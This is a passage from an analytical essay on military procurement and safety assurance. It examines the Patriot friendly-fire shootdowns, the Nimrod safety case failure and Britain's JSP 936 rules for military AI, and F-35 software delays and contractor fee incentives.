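In a third incident, on 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16, but the Patriot launched no missile. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired at it, hurting nobody. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents and found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles.

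Two of the 11 targets that the Patriots engaged were friendly aircraft. That share was high because real missiles were so rare; there were only two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The missile symbols on the screen were wrong even more often. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment, while Iraq launched only about 15 missiles. A missile symbol was therefore much more likely to be an error than a real missile, although the computers usually corrected the error before anyone fired.

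The automation also had benefits. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The board wanted operators to have more control but did not suggest abandoning the automatic mode, and Hawley agrees that defending against large missile attacks requires it.

The Patriot had made the same kind of mistake in exercises for 15 years, and far more often than once in 20,000 sorties. If the error rate in tests had been that low, the problem would have been hard to find. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without a mistake.

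### What the exercises had shown

The news agency UPI (2003) assembled much of this record within weeks of White's death. In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, the military jammed radios and IFF signals, and Patriot crews "fired on" friendly aircraft half the time when they strayed into the missiles' zone. With IFF working, crews did so 6% of the time. In a 1993 test in crowded airspace, simulated friendly fire again reached levels that the National Research Council called unacceptably high.

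In one simulation, friendly fire fell by 86% and no additional enemy aircraft got through when crews waited 60 seconds before firing. Friendly aircraft that strayed from their expected path did so for 30 to 79 seconds, and hostile ones for at least 90. But waiting works only if the computer correctly classifies the target as an aircraft. Once it had classified the Tornado as a missile, the crew had only about a minute in all.

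The problem persisted in later exercises. A spokesperson for Joint Forces Command told Boese that Patriots had targeted friendly aircraft twice in March 2000 and again in April 2002. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reported a further case in 1997, and an exercise in which a Patriot would have shot down four F-16s if its missiles had been real.

Testers had already found the error that killed the Tornado's crew. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that operational testing had shown Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the fault or cover it in operators' training.

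Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's operational test office from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that the programme's priority was to hit targets and that friendly fire did not get the same attention or money. That explanation is plausible given the Patriot's poor record against Scuds. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) put spending on the Patriot between the wars at about $3 billion, for better software and guidance and a new interceptor. The programme's managers could fix faults when they wanted to. In 1999 the new version's radar failed 2.4 times as often as expected in operational tests, but later tests showed that the problem was under control.

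The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix the encrypted IFF, which had performed very poorly in many training exercises. Divided responsibility may partly explain this. An IFF check needs working equipment on both the Patriot and the aircraft, and the Army bought the Patriot while other services and other countries bought the aircraft. Raytheon made a similar point when it told MIT Technology Review that two of the board's main criticisms went beyond the Patriot.

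The independent test office was in place, and its director knew about the friendly fire but could only report it. In the Sergeant York programme, by contrast, the main problem was that realistic tests came too late.

### Purchasing, crews and commanders

Some of those involved focused on the conduct of troops rather than the technology. Lieutenant General Dan McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces in Iraq, told reporters three weeks after White's death that what really reduces friendly fire "has nothing to do with technology". He credited disciplined units and the right orders on when to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the F/A-18 investigation had found violations of standard launch procedures, although the published summary did not explain them. According to Hawley, an Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting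 the engagement after launch. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

The best evidence for this view comes from another battery, farther south. Riggs's sources said it was ordered to fire at a second supposed missile, which was really the jet of White's flight leader. Its officers checked the flight data first and held their fire. They had more time than the crew that shot down White, but the same weapon and software.

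The 1991 war seems to support McKiernan too, because Patriots did not fire at any allied aircraft then. UPI attributes this to a "weapons hold" order, under which crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific command. But the crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves, so the same order would have let them fire. Coyle asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies. The crews thought they were shooting at missiles, because that was what their screens showed, so a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have stopped them.

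Several kinds of cause contributed to each disaster:

| Cause | Dhahran, 1991 | Shootdowns, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Short periods of use, frequent moves | Defence against heavy missile attacks, with few friendly aircraft nearby |
| Software | Incomplete correction of the clock | Broad missile criteria, false tracks, few chances to intervene |
| Testing | Endurance test only after the failure | Known misidentification, left uncorrected |
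| Training and instructions | Warning that gave no time limit | Drills that taught trust in the system |
| Decisions in the field | No restart for 100 hours, no data recorders | Missing codes and communications, order to ready launchers |

Ding attributes most of these problems to procurement. Raytheon won a contract to modernise the Patriot's software in 1985 and developed it by the "waterfall" method, in which the buyer fixes the requirements first and users try the product only near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because the crews had so little time and information.

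This explains the automatic mode well, since soldiers who had tried the mode early, in realistic conditions, might have pointed out that "ready" meant "fire". It is less convincing as a general account. The waterfall was the Pentagon's usual method, so it cannot by itself explain why the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft when other weapons did not. Ding also studied three accidents and one success, and did not compare them with waterfall projects that went well. He concedes that interference between radars would have been hard to discover during development, but the Army could have acted on it before White's death. Riggs describes an internal Army report that found a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

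Purchasing decisions seem most to blame for the Tornado shootdown. The Army paid for a weapon that hit missiles, accepted missile-identification criteria that an aircraft could meet in an ordinary descent, and kept upgrading the Patriot without removing a fault its testers had found. For the F/A-18, the blame is split more evenly between the design of the automatic mode and an officer who did not know, or did not remember, what his order would do. Purchasing mattered least in the failure at Dhahran.

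Commanders could reduce the danger faster than a new contract could, but doing so weakened the defence against missiles. After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Patriots launched nothing more in that war. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to get permission to fire, so the batteries would have offered little protection if Iraq had launched any.

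The Army later added checks before firing and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made training substantially longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reported that the same kinds of mistake continued in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

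## The Nimrod safety case and Britain's rules for military AI

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft on a routine mission over Afghanistan caught fire after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had ignited on a hot pipe in the lower fuselage, where the crew could not reach the fire and there was no automatic extinguisher.

The Nimrod's safety case, completed 18 months before the fire, concluded that the aircraft was safe. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared most of it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, endorsed it. The Nimrod was not autonomous, but buyers of autonomous weapons will rely heavily on safety cases because they cannot run enough trials to show that rare, serious failures are unlikely.

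The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* points out that he had no statutory powers and worked in ministry premises with some ministry staff. He still criticised ten people, five of them at the ministry, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

### How the fire hazard got through

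The danger had built up over decades, as BAE's predecessors fitted a hot-air duct near the fuel system in about 1969, extended it in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. In November 2004 a duct ruptured in another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes three phases. BAE carried out the first two, which were supposed to identify and assess the hazards. In the third, the ministry's Nimrod project team dealt with whatever BAE had left unresolved.

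BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both. BAE had therefore recorded the danger that probably killed the crew, but had not properly assessed it. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and, in Haddon-Cave's judgement, deliberately concealed how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

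QinetiQ could have noticed, but it never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical meeting, and signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case and did not read the reports carefully. It then assessed the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

That last decision complicates the usual account of the Nimrod as a failure of outsourcing. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely to the manufacturer. But according to his own review, civil servants and officers had considered the hazard themselves and misjudged it.

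Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but much of it dated from when the aircraft was younger, worked less hard and had not yet received all its modifications. Crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base, RAF Kinloss, could have described the aircraft as it was in 2004, but they took no part in the safety case and very few knew it existed.

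Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. In its first response, BAE said that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is partly fair, because most of the wreckage disappeared and nobody knows for certain how the fuel escaped. Haddon-Cave thought it most likely overflowed during refuelling, or, failing that, leaked from a coupling. But he had no doubt that the duct ignited it. Proper work on H73 would have dealt with that ignition source, however the fuel escaped.

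### Savings targets and lost inspectors

The ministry might have caught BAE's omissions if it had kept more of its own safety staff. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave traces their decline to a 1998 defence review. The organisation that supported aircraft in service had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. Over the same period the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits and lost its Inspectorate of Flight Safety.

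In 1998, a team that the inspectorate had set up to examine the Nimrod fleet warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Officials dismissed the team's report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then increased those demands.

The Nimrod project team's leader told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of senior supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that such pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them. The pressures explain less about QinetiQ, whose staff had not read the reports either but did not have to deliver the ministry's savings.

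A procurement delay also contributed to the accident. The ministry had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but its replacement was years late. Without the delay, the aircraft that caught fire would probably have been retired before the fire.

### The replies, and a new regulator

BAE Systems (2009) accepted "full responsibility" for its failings and apologised "unreservedly". It said it had already applied the lessons of its safety review. QinetiQ asked for time to study the report and promised to learn from it. Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth apologised again on behalf of the ministry and the RAF (Ministry of Defence, *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review*, 2009).

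Haddon-Cave had called for an independent authority to take charge of military airworthiness. On 17 December 2009 Ainsworth told Parliament that the government would create a military aviation authority and change how the ministry managed airworthiness and dealt with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The ministry would no longer leave aircraft safety to the teams that also had to meet its savings targets.

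### Who should write the safety case

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod's safety case was typical of military ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They set out to argue that a system was safe and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the consultants had followed the process and paid less attention to whether the argument was sound.

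Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to continue using them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving operators and maintainers a major part in the work. He also endorsed a suggestion by John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", since no system is absolutely safe, and should say where more work is needed.

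These are sensible reforms, but writing the safety case in-house does not guarantee a better one, since an in-house team classed H73 as tolerable. Writing it in-house is also harder for learned software. An RAF engineer could have seen the hot duct beside the Nimrod's fuel pipes, but could not inspect a neural network by eye. A ministry that excluded the vendor, which holds the training data, would have little evidence to put in the case. The ministry needs the vendor to supply the evidence and somebody else who is able and obliged to challenge it.

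QinetiQ was independent of the Nimrod's vendor, but nobody had settled what it was supposed to check. The project team had also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the work. Besides independence from the vendor, an assessor needs a defined task, access to the evidence, and something to lose by approving bad work.

### What JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to AI throughout the British military, from autonomous systems to language models in personnel offices. It separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. The ministry considers that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, so the document does not list acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

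A cover note calls the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools for applying them were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet comply are expected to understand the risk and plan how they will do so.

Throughout a system's life, the people who own its risk must judge whether the evidence justifies relying on the system. Developers must tell them about every known vulnerability that remains. Each of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a responsible AI senior officer. Its board must also send the ministry's second most senior civil servant an annual statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When a system passes from one organisation to another, the receiving officer must understand and accept its risk. The UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that all the major organisations had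 appointed responsible AI senior officers by late 2025.

Every use of AI gets one of five risk ratings. Critical and severe risks go to that same civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a ministry-wide body, and moderate and minor risks stay within the organisation. The rating reflects the risk that would remain if all safeguards were "in place and working as intended".

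This could allow a dangerous weapon to be approved at too low a level. Suppose a project team is buying an attack drone that sometimes mistakes buses for armoured vehicles. The team might rate the risk as severe without safeguards, but only moderate if an operator watches the video and cancels bad attacks. The team's own organisation could then approve the drone. But Patriot crews were also supposed to catch the computer's mistakes, and they had about a minute to do it. If the team overestimates how reliably the operator will catch mistakes, it will underestimate the risk, and the officials most likely to question the estimate will never see it.

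The ministry must have as much confidence in AI that it buys as in AI that it builds. Its teams must require vendors to show that they have the right people, processes and experience, and to support any safety argument with evidence. A vendor that builds on commercial or open-source software must explain why this has not undermined confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data must be documented. If the evidence falls short, the ministry's team may have to set up its own checks.

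JSP 936 also requires separate data for training the model, testing it during development and verifying it afterwards, with a separate team for verification. This should stop a vendor from verifying its own model on data it has already used. But the vendor may divide a single collection of pictures into three, and a drone that recognises tanks by the concrete pad under them could then pass all three stages. Collecting the verification data separately would help, but the directive only recommends this "where possible".

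The rules are weaker on contracts, which "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models over the system's life, and clear ownership of each. A team could therefore follow every "must" about suppliers and still sign a contract that leaves the training data with the vendor.

**Assuring a changed model.** When a vendor retrains a model on new data, testers must check its old behaviour as well as the new. A drone retrained on pictures of tanks in snow may get worse at recognising them in summer, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Before anyone reuses a retrained model, the risk owner must have enough information about its assumptions and known errors to understand the risk. A substantial change to the computer that runs the model also requires a new demonstration that the model works.

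The ministry must also monitor the model in use and its surroundings, in case conditions move outside those it was approved for. The directive requires this monitoring at an "appropriate rate" but sets no interval. It also doesn't specify how many tests a retrained model needs, or how large a change would send the weapon back to the people who first approved it. Ethical risk must be reassessed whenever "material changes" alter the overall risk, but each project decides what is material.

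### Would the rules have caught the Nimrod's faults?

JSP 936 answers most of the failures that Haddon-Cave described, at least on paper:

| Nimrod safety case | Rule in JSP 936 | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A relatively junior person managed it | Senior officers answer for AI, and serious risks go higher | A low rating keeps the decision at a low level |
| BAE concealed how many hazards it had left open | Risk owners must hear of all known vulnerabilities | A vendor may hide faults or avoid looking for them |
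| QinetiQ signed without reading the reports | A separate team verifies the model | The team may belong to the vendor |
| Crews and engineers took no part | Users must take part in development and testing, including after retraining | Little, if projects obey the rule |
| People trusted a 30-year record | Monitoring must continue in service | Each project decides how often |

The rule about users is the clearest improvement. The rules on independence are less convincing. The directive recommends, but does not require, an independent ethics check on large or ethically risky projects. It also does not create an AI equivalent of the aviation authority. Instead, it relies mainly on officers inside the organisations that want the AI, alongside the ministry's existing safety rules.

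JSP 936 is stricter than the old regime in one respect. It says that for some uses the difficulty of assuring AI will "simply present too much risk", and it bars the ministry from adopting AI for those uses. In 2004, nobody seems to have asked whether the Nimrod should stop flying until hazard H73 was closed. However, the directive also allows a project to argue that its AI is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. The US Army defended the Sergeant York in a similar way, by comparing it with the old Vulcan.

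### From directive to contract

JSP 936 places duties on officials, but a vendor may never have to answer for those duties unless its contract includes them. The directive's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what buyers write into contracts.

Britain has been changing how it buys military equipment at the same time. The Integrated Procurement Model of 2024 includes a "spiral" route for buying in stages. In April 2026 the ministry added a faster route for software, AI and off-the-shelf products, with the aim of awarding contracts in three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of six and a half years. These figures come from *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), Di Cooke's brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

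Cooke found that neither JSP 936's requirement for continuing assurance nor the spiral route "yet translates into concrete contractual terms". The ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical manuals, and do not cover training data or model weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves. Buyers can negotiate special terms, so some British AI contracts may cover data and weights. But a buyer with three months to award a contract is likely to start from the standard conditions.

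She proposes clauses that would give the ministry rights to the data and weights, and place copies with a neutral third party in case the vendor fails or refuses access. Contracts would also fund monitoring and retraining for the system's whole life. They would specify which events, such as falling performance or reports of incidents, prompt a decision on retraining, and who must make it.

Her most difficult proposal is a faster approval route for routine updates. Retraining on fresh data for the same kind of mission would count as routine, while a new design or a new type of mission would not. Some distinction like this is needed for soldiers to get updates in time. But retraining for the same mission can still make a model worse at tasks it used to do well, so the fast route would need to keep JSP 936's tests of old behaviour. For an attack drone, these ought to check that it still does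 not attack civilian vehicles.

Faster procurement is not necessarily less safe. BAE, QinetiQ and the ministry spent nearly four years on the Nimrod's safety case and still missed the main danger. The three-month target is for awarding the contract, so testing can continue afterwards if the contract provides for it and the ministry has people who can judge the results.

### Buyers who can read the evidence

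The Ministry of Defence may not have enough people with AI expertise. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, published in January 2025, examined the ministry's ability to adopt AI. Computer Weekly reported that the committee saw a gap between "rhetoric and reality" and considered the defence AI sector under-developed. According to CSIS, the committee also found a shortage of AI staff and little AI expertise among those who decide what to buy.

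Emma Lewell-Buck, who spoke for the sub-committee behind the report, told the Commons that its members "still do not have a clear picture" of the ministry's work on AI (Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025)). This matters because the ministry's assurance system is supposed to reassure Parliament as well as ministers.

The ministry has since begun to fill some of the gaps. Its commercial staff helped develop a training course called "How to buy AI". In March 2026 its Defence AI Centre opened the AI Model Arena, a service for testing vendors' models, as Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports. CSIS describes tests in realistic missions, with varied inputs and hostile interference, which should reveal more than a vendor's demonstration. But the Arena is not permanent, and there is no set process for using its results to monitor a system after purchase.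 The Defence AI Centre also published a handbook in 2026 that indicates what evidence the ministry expects from suppliers, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

Outsiders still have little evidence of how the rules work for weapons. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026. An undated page of *Supporting Resources* for military AI projects says the directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public. Hogan Lovells used a fictional case to illustrate how the rules might affect a contract.

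CSIS also wants the ministry to buy assurance as a service from accredited companies that have no part in the system they assess. This would bring in scarce skills, but Haddon-Cave advised doing the work in-house. The ministry could combine the two approaches by having outside specialists run the tests and its own staff write the risk case. It would still have to specify what the assessors examine, give them access to the vendor's data and employ people who read their reports before signing.

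## The F-35 fighter: paying for software before it works

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. A pilot flies it and decides what to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But much of what it can do depends on software, and auditors and testers have spent years recording what happened when the Pentagon paid for that software before it worked.

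The F-35 is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) put the cost of developing and buying the US fleet at $485 billion, about twice the 2001 estimate.

### Building before the tests are over

Concurrency means producing aircraft while engineers are still testing the design. Pilots get aircraft sooner, and factories and suppliers stay busy. But if testers find a cracked part after factories have built hundreds of aircraft, engineers have to change the production line and repair the whole fleet instead of correcting only the design and one prototype.

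Lockheed started producing F-35s in 2006. The first full round of operational testing ended in September 2023, and officials approved full-rate production in March 2024. The 1983 law on operational testing allows production to start before testing ends because it exempts the first batches, which for the F-35 covered about 18 years of production.

When Lockheed wants to deliver an aircraft that does not fully meet the contract, it asks for a "major variance". GAO counted 830 different variances, of which 475 were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. Aircraft built in recent years have arrived with about 40 each. Some parts crack or corrode early, and others will not last the required 8,000 flight hours. Programme officials blamed concurrency for most of the variances. They told GAO that most were low risk, but could not produce data to support this because the details were scattered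 across hundreds of documents. As with the open hazards in the Nimrod's safety case, a few variances may matter a great deal and the rest hardly at all, but the programme's database does not record which.

### One upgrade, three years late

Concurrency with software can cost more than it seems to, even though an update costs less than a new wing. One example is Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion upgrade that gives the F-35 a new main computer, more memory and new cockpit displays. Many of the improvements known as Block 4, which include new weapons and radar functions, depend on this hardware. Before Lockheed could add anything new, it had to make the F-35's existing combat functions run on the new computer.

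The Pentagon expected TR-3, a package of hardware and software upgrades for the F-35, in April 2023, according to Defense One's *The jets were late. Lockheed got on-time bonuses anyway* (2025). The first test flight took place only about three months earlier, according to Losey's *F-35 undergoes first test flight with TR-3 hardware, software upgrades* (2023). The software was not ready in time, so the US military stopped accepting new jets for a year. Lockheed kept building them and parked them at its own sites.

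By July 2024 officials thought it too risky to leave what could become more than 100 aircraft parked there, so they agreed to accept jets with a cut-down version of the software that lacked some combat functions older F-35s already had. General James Hecker, the commander of US air forces in Europe, warned that month, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over" (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*).

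In June 2025 a Lockheed executive told reporters that the company believed the software was finished, apart from one combat capability that still needed validation. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the official sign-off was up to the government. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin announced the "completion of TR-3" in *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026).

However, the operational test office (DOT&E) reports in *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), that US forces had received 158 TR-3 aircraft by September 2025, none of them capable of combat.

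Lockheed had told Defense One that it had completed all the hardware and software "that support the TR-3 contract". Both accounts could be accurate, because a vendor can deliver everything in its contract while the military still lacks a jet it can use in combat. Similarly, Ford's warranty on the Sergeant York covered developmental tests but not battle conditions.

In February 2026 the programme began fitting TR-3 to three F-35Bs already in service, and it had returned two of them by late May, according to Carmona (2026) of the programme office. But a late radar was causing the same kind of problem. Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* reported in June that Lockheed had delivered six jets with no radar at all because a new model was not ready.

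Block 4 has slipped further. In 2018 the programme planned to deliver 66 improvements by 2026, but it now plans to deliver a smaller set by 2031 at the earliest. The estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, and the programme had not updated that estimate when GAO reported in September 2025.

### What the testers found

Test pilots found that the TR-3 software did not start up reliably, and that the radar and cockpit displays had faults on the ground and in flight. The programme office itself classed the first two versions of the software meant for military units as unsuitable for operational testing.

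The software for the older computers, which nearly the whole fleet still used, was also in trouble. Each release goes through several iterations as testers find faults and Lockheed corrects them. The test office compared the last three releases:

| Release | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | Planned release date | Actual release date | All planned functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
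| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not released by September 2025 | No |

Release 30R07 came out on time, but without some of what the programme had planned for it. A buyer that judged releases only by date would have rated it the most successful of the three.

Operational testers stopped work on software version 30R08 in February 2024 because of critical faults and instability, and resumed only limited testing that October. In fiscal 2025 they filed 17 deficiency reports, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which the test office took as a sign that nobody had adequately checked old functions after each change. The latest version was more stable, and full operational testing began in September 2025.

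The test office called 30R08, the software for the older computers, "predominantly unusable" for further operational tests during most of the year. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) applied a similar phrase to TR-3, but the office was describing 30R08. That software was still in development, so the office's description did not mean that the F-35s flying over Iran were unusable.

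When an F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight, which the office warned could have severe consequences in combat. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the maintenance system cannot log resets automatically and pilots have tended not to report them. Reliability figures therefore overstate the aircraft's stability. The Army had a similar problem with the Patriot, whose data recorders were missing in 1991 and broken in 2003.

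The government itself caused some of the obstacles to testing. Testers need about 12 suitably equipped aircraft to have eight ready for most missions, and funding and contracting delays made that difficult. They also completed only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests, mainly because the test team had lost staff. For battles too complex to stage with real aircraft, they use a simulator, which needs a new model of the F-35 for each software release. The programme had contracted for only one such model beyond the following year's release. The office called this "unacceptable".

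### Bonuses for late aircraft

Lockheed delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. GAO found that TR-3 was the main cause in 2024, along with shortages of parts.

Lockheed earns a basic profit calculated as a percentage of each aircraft's cost, and can earn further fees for good performance. Under the contract for production lots 12 to 14, the fee for on-time delivery shrank with each day of delay but did not reach zero until an aircraft was 60 days late. Lockheed therefore earned a large share of this fee for lots 13 and 14 even though it delivered aircraft late. GAO put Lockheed's performance fees at hundreds of millions of dollars in total.

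Officials realised that the TR-3 delays would cost Lockheed most of its on-time fee for the next lots, so they changed the contract to let it earn some of the money in other ways. More than $100 million went to better software laboratories, and more than $100 million to repairs, TR-3 hardware, a late sensor system and test equipment. The change was defensible because the money went towards problems that were delaying the aircraft, but it also taught Lockheed that the government might set an easier target if the company missed one badly enough.

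In 2024 the programme used a stronger incentive by tying part of the payment for each jet to working software. It withheld about $5 million for each jet that could not fight, and would release part of the money when Lockheed met conditions such as showing that the weapons worked. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 such jets, so the total withheld would be about $870 million. Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Retaining Funding for Fighter Pending TR-3 Qualification* quotes Lockheed telling investors that it was making "significant investments in development". The government still paid most of each jet's price up front.

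Fees for keeping the jets ready to fly had similar faults. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the share of time that US F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38% to 25%, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Air Force officials blamed the latest drop partly on new jets with unfinished software, as well as on corrosion and scarce parts. From 2020 to 2023, Lockheed earned over $114 million of about $269 million in fees meant to improve readiness and the supply of parts. It could earn part of the fee even when readiness was well below the armed services' requirements. The contract also let the two sides adjust the figures for problems outside Lockheed's control, such as maintenance the services had delayed. GAO found the adjustments valid under the contract, but they raised the fees for mission readiness from an estimated $30 million to over $55 million.

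Programme officials defended the low targets by saying that Lockheed had a lot of leverage in negotiations and would have considered the services' requirements impossible. They later tied the fees to the supply of parts instead of readiness, because Lockheed controls supply more directly. That is fairer to Lockheed, but it also plans and manages much of the maintenance, and no fee now depends on how well it does that work.

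The Pentagon agreed to reconsider the production fees by September 2026. In October, the Pentagon and Lockheed announced a proposed ten-year framework to build and maintain 850 US F-35s (Singsit, 2026, *US and Lockheed Martin set out 10-year framework for F-35 production*). The plan keeps production at 156 aircraft a year for all customers (Revell, 2026, *Lockheed Martin unveils 10-year framework to produce 850 F-35 fighter jets*). Lockheed delivered a record 191 F-35s in 2025, but 74 of the first 80 had been due in 2023 or 2024.

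### Dependence on one vendor

Lockheed's leverage comes partly from technical data and source code that the government did not buy. Technical data include drawings, repair instructions and software documentation. Source code is the text that programmers write and edit. Without it, a government can run the software and observe a fault, but it cannot easily find the cause, fix the fault or hire another company to do so.

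GAO warned in 2014 that if the Pentagon did not settle its data needs early, the data and software might be unavailable or unaffordable later. The Pentagon agreed to write an intellectual property strategy but had not finished it by 2026. Long negotiations with vendors and the cost of data stopped many planned maintenance projects before they began. Military mechanics still cannot repair some serious corrosion without the contractor's help because they lack the data. Data rights also caused problems for officials who wanted a shared digital record of the F-35's design, which could speed up development and testing.

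This evidence is strongest for repairs. It is weaker on whether better access to source code would have stabilised TR-3, since Lockheed had the code and still struggled. With access and engineers who understood the code, the government could have looked for the causes itself and threatened more credibly to change supplier.

The F-35's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which tracks maintenance but cannot log resets, has been another long-running problem. The Pentagon is replacing it with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), but ALIS was still in use in fiscal 2025. The plan includes moving ALIS software onto ODIN. Every year since fiscal 2022, the test office has urged the programme to verify first that it has corrected the security faults in ALIS, so that they do not end up in the new system.

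### Late and expensive, but was it unsafe?

The delays, rising costs and acceptance of jets that could not fight are well established, but neither GAO nor the test office attributes any death or attack on the wrong target to TR-3 or to the F-35's contracts. It is uncertain how much of the delay a better contract would have prevented. GAO traced the delay to an immature computer design, unstable software and late sensors, all of which can occur in a well-run programme. The contracts more clearly affected who paid for the delay.

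The military also limited the danger by using the unfinished jets for training. Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, who ran the programme, said in early 2025 that pilots could train, including for combat, in all of the more than 100 TR-3 jets delivered by then (Defense News' *Key tests for latest F-35s will begin in 2026*). This was a sensible use of aircraft that might otherwise have sat in storage. The Army, by contrast, took the Patriot to war in 2003 with a fault that its testers had already found.

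### Lessons for autonomy software

Paying on delivery could cause the same problem with autonomous weapons. An army might accept attack drones now on the promise that a later update will stop them mistaking buses for armoured vehicles. Once the vendor has most of the money, it may gain more by building the next batch than by finishing the update. The army would need to withhold enough money to make finishing the update more profitable, and pay it only after independent tests. It would also need to forbid autonomous attacks until then, which would leave the drones with fewer peacetime uses than a fighter that can train pilots.

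Updates that break old functions would be more dangerous in a drone than in an F-35. An F-35 pilot can notice that the radar has failed and reset it, but there may be nobody to notice a fault in a drone that has lost its radio link. Retraining a learned model can also worsen its behaviour in ways engineers cannot find by reading the code. Testers would therefore need the vendor's training data and automatic records of failures, and the army would have to require both in the contract.

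These problems may also affect the F-35. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that it had flight-tested an AI model that identifies other objects and shows its conclusion on the pilot's display. Misidentification led Patriot crews to shoot down friendly aircraft.

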